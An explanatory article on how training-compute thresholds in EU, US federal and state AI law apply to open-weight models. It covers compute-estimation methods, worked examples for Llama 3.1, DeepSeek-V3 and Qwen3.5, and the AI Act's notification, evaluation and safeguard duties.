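# Training-compute thresholds and the release of open-weight AI models

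## What open-weight models and compute thresholds are

A training-compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation set by law. If a developer uses more than that amount to train an AI model, the law attaches duties to the model or presumes something about it. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order of 2023 set one at 10^26. Both thresholds apply to models that a company keeps on its own servers and to open-weight models, which the public can download. Open-weight models are the harder case because the threshold covers the developer's training of the model, while other people go on using and altering it for years afterwards.

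### Open weights, open source and hosted models

A downloaded open-weight model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training exposes the model to data and adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful outputs. US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defined a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's output in response to an input. Anyone who has the weights, a description of how they fit together (the architecture) and enough hardware can run the model without asking its maker.

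An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download and run, even if the licence restricts their use or the developer discloses little about the training data. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, uses the term this way in its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024). In its own 2024 report, NTIA, the US Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency, listed Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI among the developers of open-weight models, but added that they had not always released their most advanced ones.

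"Open source" is a narrower term than "open-weight", though people often use the two interchangeably. For the purposes of the AI Act, the European Commission's *General FAQ* requires an open-source model to have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, to be free of monetisation, and to have public weights, architecture and usage information. A model with public weights is therefore open-weight but not open source if its licence excludes certain users or uses. The Commission's list does not include training data, so a model can qualify while its data stay private, though the developer must still publish a summary of them.

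A hosted model is one that people can reach only through its provider's service. The user's text goes to the provider's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Software developers usually connect to such a service through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The European Commission considers a model placed on the market when it is first offered, whether through an API or as a download, so whether the AI Act applies does not depend on the manner of release. How much the provider can still do about the model after release does depend on it.

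A developer cannot take back weights it has published. Hugging Face or another site can delete the file, but NTIA points out that people who already have a copy can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a protocol for sending files directly between users, so no single website controlled its distribution even at the start.

The developer also gives up control over how people use the model, and usually does not know what they do with it. It cannot moderate requests, close abusive accounts, or stop users from training the model further (fine-tuning), including to remove its safeguards. The 2023 order described the removal of safeguards as a security risk of widely available weights, but also credited such weights with substantial benefits to innovation. NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall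 than hosted models, although users find prompts that defeat hosted models' safeguards and some providers sell fine-tuning through their APIs. A hosted model's provider can also fix a flaw by patching the one copy that everybody uses, whereas the publisher of open weights can only post a better version, which people may not switch to.

### FLOP as a total

A compute threshold is set in floating-point operations (FLOP) and applies to the total number performed over all of training. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers stored in a form close to scientific notation, such as 12345 × 10^-3 for 12.345.

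Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article of 2025, liken the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second is then the car's speed. A worked example comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI training, can perform 312 trillion operations a second at one common level of precision. Over a week that makes

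312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Reaching 10^25 FLOP at that rate would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or roughly a thousand running for a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

The 2023 order used both kinds of number. It set a reporting threshold for models at a total of 10^26 operations and another for computing clusters at 10^20 operations *per second*. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in about 28 hours and the order's own 10^26 in under twelve days. The order also counted both integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) and floating-point operations, while the AI Act mentions only the latter. This difference matters little in practice because most AI training now uses floating-point arithmetic. It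 matters more that the order did not specify which stages of training count toward the total.

### Why regulators chose training compute

Legislators wanted to single out the models that could do large-scale harm, but nobody could measure that directly. Training compute offered an indirect measure. Researchers had found that as the compute used to train a model increases, its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers, falls fairly predictably. These relationships are known as scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage when misused and have more people relying on them. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but acknowledge that the links between compute, capability and risk are loose. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least over some range of sizes,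 and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends heavily on matters outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope when they do. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and people still disagree about whether it is good enough.

Training compute is also practical to use because it can be estimated early. Once a developer has chosen an architecture and a quantity of data, it can calculate the total before training begins, and it has good reason to do so when the run will cost millions of dollars. Capability tests require a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Compute is also hard to game, because with a given training method, using less of it produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can tune a model to do well on a particular benchmark. A cloud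 company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Finally, the cost of compute keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run. They assumed a low hourly rate for the chips and left out salaries and experiments, so the true cost of such a model is higher. But hardware gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold that only large companies could cross in 2024 will eventually be within reach of smaller ones.

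### What a threshold can do

A law can attach different consequences to the same compute threshold. It can require developers to report any model above the threshold to the authorities and supply certain facts about it. It can presume that such a model is highly capable unless someone shows otherwise. Or it can prohibit training or releasing the model, either outright or without a licence. Public argument about "compute limits" tends to confuse these consequences, but the difference is large for open-weight models, because a developer can still publish a model that it has to report, but not one that is banned.

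The US order of 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report their training plans, how they protected their weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The reporting threshold was to be 10^26 until the Secretary defined something better, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reporting provisions did not bar anyone from training a model or publishing its weights. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his order of June 2026 relies on voluntary review before release and uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to identify the models to review.

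Under the EU AI Act's current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". "General-purpose" is the Act's term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The presumption puts the model in the class of models with systemic risk, whose providers have extra duties of testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The provider must notify the Commission and may argue that its model does not belong in this class, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Crossing the threshold does not in itself make it unlawful to publish the model's weights.

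The EU's other figure, 10^23, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission introduced it in guidelines published in July 2025, and describes it as typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. A model above this figure that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose, but some models above it do not qualify and some below it do. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

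California and New York both include a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations in their definitions of a "frontier model", according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These laws are closest to the reporting kind. Their requirements include disclosing safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review.

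| Line | Where it appears | What crossing it does | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Indicates that a model is general-purpose | Non-binding guidance, in use since 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Creates a contestable presumption that leads to systemic-risk duties | In force; duties apply since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
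| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 | Triggered reports to the federal government | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | Helps define a "frontier model", whose developer owes disclosures | Signed into law 29 September 2025 |
| 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act | Helps define a "frontier model", whose developer owes disclosures | Signed 19 December 2025, then amended; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

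The date for EU fines comes from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), which also confirms that the summer's amendments to the Act, widely reported as a postponement, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The duties on general-purpose models already applied. In the US House, the FRONTIER Act would bring back the 10^26 compute threshold at the federal level. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it.

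None of the thresholds in the table prohibits anything by itself, and academic defenders of compute thresholds recommend using them this way. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to filter models and trigger further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler would use it to decide who must examine a model more closely, and would then use the results of that examination to decide which precautions the developer must take.

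### A fixed number and a model that changes

The provider of a hosted model can continue this sequence after launch by watching how people use the model, testing it again, and tightening its restrictions or withdrawing it if the first assessment was wrong. With open weights, the closer look must happen before release to affect the decision to release, so an early measure like training compute is more valuable for open models than for hosted ones.

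Releasing a model's weights also makes the crudeness of the compute measure matter more. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done on a model after its main training run can improve it by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. On the figures they had in 2024, fine-tuning typically adds only about 1% to the compute. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the EU line. At the top of those estimates, later work by other people could make it perform like a model trained with between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while barely changing the total compute spent on it. That is an outer bound, since developers usually make many of these improvements themselves before they publish. But the people who make the rest may have no contact with the original developer, and some will remove safeguards. It is therefore much less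 clear for open-weight models than for hosted ones how well a number fixed by the training run can represent risks that arise only after release, in copies the developer can neither see nor recall.

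## How training compute is counted for a published model

A model's weights do not record how much computation was used to train it. The file is the same size whether the developer trained the model on one trillion words or fifty trillion, so the figure compared with the 10^25 FLOP threshold is always an estimate, and usually the developer's own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also introduced the 10^23 figure, explain in an annex how to make this estimate. A provider may use any method, as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. The annex describes two methods, one that adds up the operations the model's design requires and one that works from the chips used and how long they ran.

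### Estimating from the model's design

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For large models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the architecture-based estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Repeated text counts each time the model processes it. In one of the annex's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

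Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, attribute the factor of 6 to two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter.

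Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an easy case. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own report, it is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total for pre-training, the main stage in which the model learns to predict text. That total is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and well short of 10^26. It would still fall between the two if it were off by 30%. Meta would have had to train a model of this size on fewer than about 4.1 trillion tokens to stay under 10^25.

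The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. About 5% of Llama's training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and the rest used texts of about 8,000. When Erben and colleagues allowed for this, their total rose from 3.8 × 10^25 to 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula was good enough. They warn that it would need refining if developers began to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The Commission's annex limits the formula to "large" models, meaning those whose parameters far outnumber one-twelfth of the tokens in the model's context. Practically every current language model passes that test, however long its training texts are.

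DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs more care because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters the estimate is

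6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a third of the EU threshold. With all 671 billion it would be 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and on the wrong side of the line. The annex makes this mistake easy, since it defines P as the total number of parameters and gives no separate formula for mixture-of-experts models. But it offers the formula only for dense models. Its general method is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, and a parameter that sits idle performs no operations. Erben and colleagues state the rule outright: count only the parameters that are active in each forward pass.

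The distinction also matters for DeepSeek's later models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design that keeps the mixture-of-experts approach and extends it to the first few blocks of the network, which were dense in V3.

### Estimating from the chips

The hardware-based estimate is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak which the chips achieve. Developers often publish N × L as a single figure in GPU-hours (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual kind of AI chip). Multiplying by 3,600 turns GPU-hours into GPU-seconds.

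U is hard to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier calculation, and according to Erben and colleagues, U is usually 20% to 60% for language models. H depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An Nvidia chip that supports 8-bit numbers can perform about twice as many operations per second with them as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the estimate must use the chip's peak speed for the format the developer trained in.

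In one of the Commission's own examples, the choice of method could decide whether a model is above or below the 10^23 FLOP threshold. The annex describes an unnamed model with one billion parameters, which its developer trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But for 6 × P × D to give the same answer, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Presumably the real utilisation was far below 50%, or the chips were also doing something else, such as running a larger model whose outputs the small one learned from.

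For Llama 3.1 405B the two methods agree much better. Erben and colleagues put Meta's cluster at 16,384 H100s, whose combined peak at 16-bit precision is about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They also say that large training runs usually last two to four months. Two months at 20% utilisation would come to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and four months at 60% would come to 1.0 × 10^26. The model could therefore be placed above the EU threshold without any knowledge of its training data. To match the design-based estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, the cluster would have needed about 68 days, or 27 million GPU-hours. The range is wide mainly because the duration and utilisation are unknown. Hardware failures add very little to it, since chips failed about every three hours during the Llama 3 training but this lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

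DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, so here the calculation can start from a measured quantity. Training took 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic:

(2.788 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × U ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 × U

At 16-bit precision, the chips could not have reached 10^25 FLOP even if they had run at full speed throughout. But DeepSeek did some of its training in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the peak speed. If all of the training had run at 8-bit precision, utilisation of 20% to 60% would give between 4.0 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the total could have exceeded the threshold. The design-based estimate, calculated from the number of active parameters and tokens, puts the total below the threshold, at only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This implies that the chips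 ran at about 17% of their 8-bit peak, or 33% of their 16-bit peak.

Erben and colleagues want providers to report two estimates, one based on the model's design and one on the chips used, so that each can be checked against the other. They compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the 30% margin the Commission allows. They propose taking the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, though an appendix to the same study uses the harmonic mean instead. If the design pointed to 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the chips to 1.12 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The Commission did not adopt this idea, so a provider may choose a single method, and that choice could determine whether a model near the threshold is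 counted as above or below it.

### What "cumulative" includes

The result of either formula depends on which computation the user includes. The AI Act's threshold applies to the cumulative computation used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, extends this to activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

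For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission says providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". For models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that goes directly into updating the parameters. The same model can therefore have two valid totals, a smaller one for the 10^23 threshold and a larger one for the 10^25 threshold.

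Erben and colleagues propose a different way to count compute toward the 10^25 threshold. By default, they would include any computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they would count a computation if it updates those parameters itself or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The two approaches agree on most items but differ on synthetic data and combined models.

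| Computation | European Commission, for the 10^25 line | Erben and colleagues, proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement learning | No specific entry; the general rule covers it | Count, including material the model generates for its own training |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
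| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Training a parent (teacher) model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out if the teacher is fixed; count only running it |
| Weights taken from earlier models | Count the compute behind them | Count, with a lower figure for some combinations |
| Training reward models | Leave out | Generally leave out |
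| Tests, red-teaming and failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and is updated so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The compute used for the updates clearly counts. The compute used for the attempts should count too, since the model could not have learned without them, and they can take far more compute than the updates. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP used to train on it. Language models do not usually search this heavily, but applying 6 × P × D only to the tokens used for updates would still leave out the compute used to generate the attempts.

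The amount of compute that later training stages add varies a lot between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues make an educated guess of about 1% for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. In DeepSeek-V3's published figures, the training that followed pre-training and the extension to longer texts took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%. But post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, according to an estimate Erben and colleagues cite. A rule that counted only pre-training would have missed little compute in 2024, but it would become less accurate as developers moved more work into reinforcement learning.

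Synthetic data, which is training text generated by a model, could change the total even more. Suppose a developer uses an existing model to write training examples and keeps one in ten. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate all ten, because the developer needed the nine rejected examples to select the good one. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter. If the two models are the same size, each retained token therefore takes about 20 FLOP per parameter to generate and another 6 to train on, so generating the data would account for more than three-quarters of the total.

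If the developer publishes the dataset, however, the compute used to generate it is not counted, because nobody can reliably distinguish public synthetic text from other public text. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data and report different totals because only one published its dataset. Erben and colleagues propose excluding all reusable synthetic data, which would avoid this problem. They argue that such data resemble any other dataset, and that an auditor could rarely tell which model had generated them. They acknowledge that their approach fits poorly with the recital, which includes synthetic data generation in the count. The Commission's rule is closer to the text of the Act but much harder to check.

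When a model is distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model, the Commission leaves out the compute that trained the parent. It does count the forward passes that produce private synthetic data, which would include passes through the parent. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on material from one of its R1 models, so V3's total would include the compute used to generate that material but not the compute used to train R1. The generation is unlikely to have made a difference to whether V3 crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the parent had as many active parameters as V3, it would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens to push V3 over, six times the size of V3's pre-training dataset. Excluding the parent's own training matters more, because it lets a small model acquire abilities that were developed with someone else's compute.

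A developer can also start from existing weights, or merge the weights of several models. Suppose it builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission counts the compute behind all the combined weights, so the total is at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, arguing that a combined model mostly reuses abilities its components already have. They acknowledge that this would let a developer hide compute by assembling a large model from smaller ones. The Commission's method prevents this but may overstate what the combined model can do.

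The exclusions for tests and failed experiments are less controversial. The total leaves out computation for research that only gave the staff knowledge, and for repeating intermediate steps to save memory. The chips still perform this work, so a total taken from a complete log of their activity will be higher than the legal figure. DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU hours already exclude earlier research and trial runs, roughly as the guidelines would require.

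### What outsiders can check

Publishing the weights lets anyone verify the parameter count, one of the two main inputs to the design-based estimate. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters layer by layer from the dimensions of its parts. A typical layer has 257 experts, each containing three 7,168-by-2,048 matrices, which comes to about 11.3 billion parameters before counting the rest of the layer. The published architecture also determines how many experts handle each token, so an outsider can check the number of active parameters as well. The provider of a hosted model can keep all of this secret.

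Anyone with a model's weights can confirm its active parameter count, but not how much text it was trained on or how often the developer repeated that text. For those, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to publish. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists compute estimates for 15 models. One is Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Its estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP relies on the developer's figure of 17 trillion training tokens.

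Outsiders have no usable record of the compute used for reinforcement learning or for generating synthetic samples that were later rejected, although both count toward the EU threshold. They can't see abandoned training runs either, but these matter less because the Commission excludes failed experiments. If a supposedly abandoned run contributed weights to the final model, however, its compute belongs in the total, and outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

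A model's performance gives some indication of its training compute, because models trained with more compute tend to predict text better. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators investigate a model that does unusually well for its declared compute. Open weights make this easier, because the tester can be sure of examining the released model. But good data or distillation could produce the same result, so a high score justifies further questions and proves little by itself.

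Regulators can request information that is not public. The AI Act requires providers to document their computational resources and energy consumption for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, although qualifying open-source models below the systemic-risk line are exempt. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator compare estimates based on design, chips and electricity, and treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so a provider could report a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP as 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, without raising suspicion. A provider that falsified all its inputs consistently could understate its compute by more. Records from cloud companies would be harder to falsify, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments'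 help to get them.

### A 2026 model without a confirmed token count

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is named for its size. It has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) compared it with other recent models on a set of tests that leans toward legal work. It averaged 73.0%, a little ahead of DeepSeek-V4 Pro at 71.9% and behind the open-weight Kimi K3 at 75.7%.

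Without a confirmed token count, one can only try plausible values. At 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta and DeepSeek used for the models above, pre-training would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. *UberWeb* gives a count of 36 trillion tokens for several models in Alibaba's previous generation, Qwen3. Pre-training on that many tokens would take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and doubling the count to 72 trillion would bring it to 7.3 × 10^24. If later training took 20% of the total, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, total training compute would be between about 1.9 × 10^24 and 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

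All of these values are below the EU threshold of 10^25, and pre-training alone would not reach it until about 98 trillion tokens. The model is therefore probably under the threshold, but the Commission's 30% margin around the top of the range would include it. The range also leaves out the compute used to generate private synthetic data. In the middle case, with 36 trillion tokens and the extra 20%, Alibaba could have generated about 160 trillion tokens with a model of the same active size before crossing the threshold. With a generator ten times as large, 16 trillion would be enough. Neither figure can be ruled out from the weights.

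Uncertainty about the compute used to train Alibaba's model also affects anyone who builds on it. Thomson Reuters trained the model for three more weeks on no more than 368 chips, and could measure precisely how much compute it used. It would still need Alibaba's figure to calculate the cumulative total under the Commission's rule on reused weights.

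## What EU law requires of an open model above 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate its training compute before the main training run begins, since the figure can be calculated in advance. If the total is above 10^25 FLOP, three articles of the AI Act apply. Article 51 classifies the model as one with systemic risk, Article 52 sets the procedure for notifying the Commission and contesting the classification, and Article 55 lists the extra duties. None of them has a separate rule for open weights. The Commission confirms in its FAQ that the provider of a model with systemic risk must meet every obligation even if the model is open source, including the documentation duties from which other open-source models are exempt.

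### Notification

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, so the Commission does not have to prove it for each model. The Commission can adopt further indicators, but until it does, only training compute triggers the duty to notify.

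The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Because of those last words, the deadline usually falls early. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows as soon as it settles the plan that it will cross the threshold, months before it has any weights to publish. A company whose plan stays under the threshold must keep checking its compute throughout training and any further development of the model.

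This continuing check could impose new duties on an open-weight developer for a version it has already released. Suppose it publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it with another 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission, which treats everything a provider builds on the same large pre-training run as one model. On that reading, the new duties also cover the first version, which other people have already downloaded.

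The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it. The Commission accepts errors of 30%, so the second significant figure means little. The guidelines do not list the planned form of release among the notification's contents, so the first notification for a future open-weight model may look the same as one for a hosted model.

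### Contesting the presumption

When a provider notifies the European Commission of a model, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission will check whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The evidence can include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished.

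The best argument is probably that the model is well behind the leading ones. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 unless the Commission amends it, but the standard for "high impact" rises as the most advanced models improve. An open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have a better case in 2026 than in 2024. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption, because it regards them as a way of meeting the duties. That rule is easy to defend for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

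Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The provider must comply while it waits or postpone its release. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission has to send it a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

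Even after acceptance, the provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. An open-weight provider controls fewer of those facts than a closed-weight provider does. If someone else's fine-tuning turned a middling model into a leading one, the facts behind the original decision would no longer hold. The guidelines do not settle whether the provider must notify again when someone else made the change.

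### Designation below the threshold

If an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of the threshold compute, enters the systemic-risk class, it will most likely be because the Commission designates it as equivalent to models above the threshold.

The Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act together. *Recital 111*, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists among the criteria the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy. Users of an open-weight model are hard to count. Its provider may know the number of downloads from the official page, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

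The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in late July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

After a designation under Annex XIII, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. A hosted provider can respond by restricting its service, but for an open-weight provider, duties designed to shape a release may begin only after the release. The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but only after six months and with new reasons. If the Commission instead designates a model because its provider crossed the threshold and failed to notify, the duties apply from when the threshold was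 crossed, and the Commission can impose a fine.

### Evaluation and the decision to release

Article 55 places four main duties on the provider. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article gives little detail on how to meet these duties, but lets providers rely on a code of practice until European standards exist. A provider that does not follow the code must show that it complies by other means. The European Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with those in the code, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information.

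*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the measures for models with systemic risk in its safety and security chapter. A company that signs must complete a written framework for managing risk within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must then carry out a full risk assessment and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. By the day of release, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies this decision. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

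The company can release the model before the AI Office approves the report. It can also submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. This delay matters more for an open model because its weights could have been circulating for three weeks when the Office raises a problem, whereas the provider of a hosted model can still change or withdraw the service.

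A provider that plans to publish a model's weights can still evaluate it thoroughly, but publication affects which results should decide whether to release it. Samwald and colleagues list the release strategy, and the ease with which an attacker can remove safeguards, among the sources of systemic risk. The Model Report they describe must compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose abilities testers have worked systematically to bring out. The results with safeguards describe roughly what the public will get from a hosted model. The fully elicited results are closer to what a determined user can get from a download, so an open-weight provider has reason to base its decision on them.

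Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights counts as giving access, but a developer that publishes only the version it trained to refuse dangerous requests would normally still have to arrange access to any version without that training.

The Code relaxes some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference. The new model's benchmark scores must be equal or lower, and the provider must also know of no difference in characteristics that would materially raise the risk. A provider would struggle to qualify an open-weight release by comparison with an equally capable hosted model whose safety depended on filters that its provider ran.

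### Safeguards that users can remove

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the provider releases the model. Samwald and colleagues give examples of safeguards, some of which would remain much more effective than others once the model is downloaded.

A user who runs a downloaded copy of a model can leave out any filters on its inputs and outputs. Training the model to refuse certain requests changes the weights, but further training can undo it. Removing dangerous material from the training data should be harder to reverse, because the user has to find the missing material and train the model on it. The Code also gives staged access as an example, including "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A provider could offer a hosted version for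 some months, watch how people use it, and then decide whether to publish the weights.

A model might be able to give real help with making a nerve agent but be trained to refuse. If the developer hosts the model, the refusals, together with filters and the power to close accounts, might reduce the risk enough. But if testers can train the refusals away in an afternoon, those refusals offer little protection once the weights can be downloaded. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or deactivating safeguards, and a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. The developer should therefore keep this model hosted or remove the dangerous ability before publishing the weights.

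The Code's rules on removable safeguards are rather strict on paper, but their weak point is that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company must normally define and justify measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The Code does not specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard has to withstand. Two companies with similar models and the same test results could therefore make different decisions about whether to publish.

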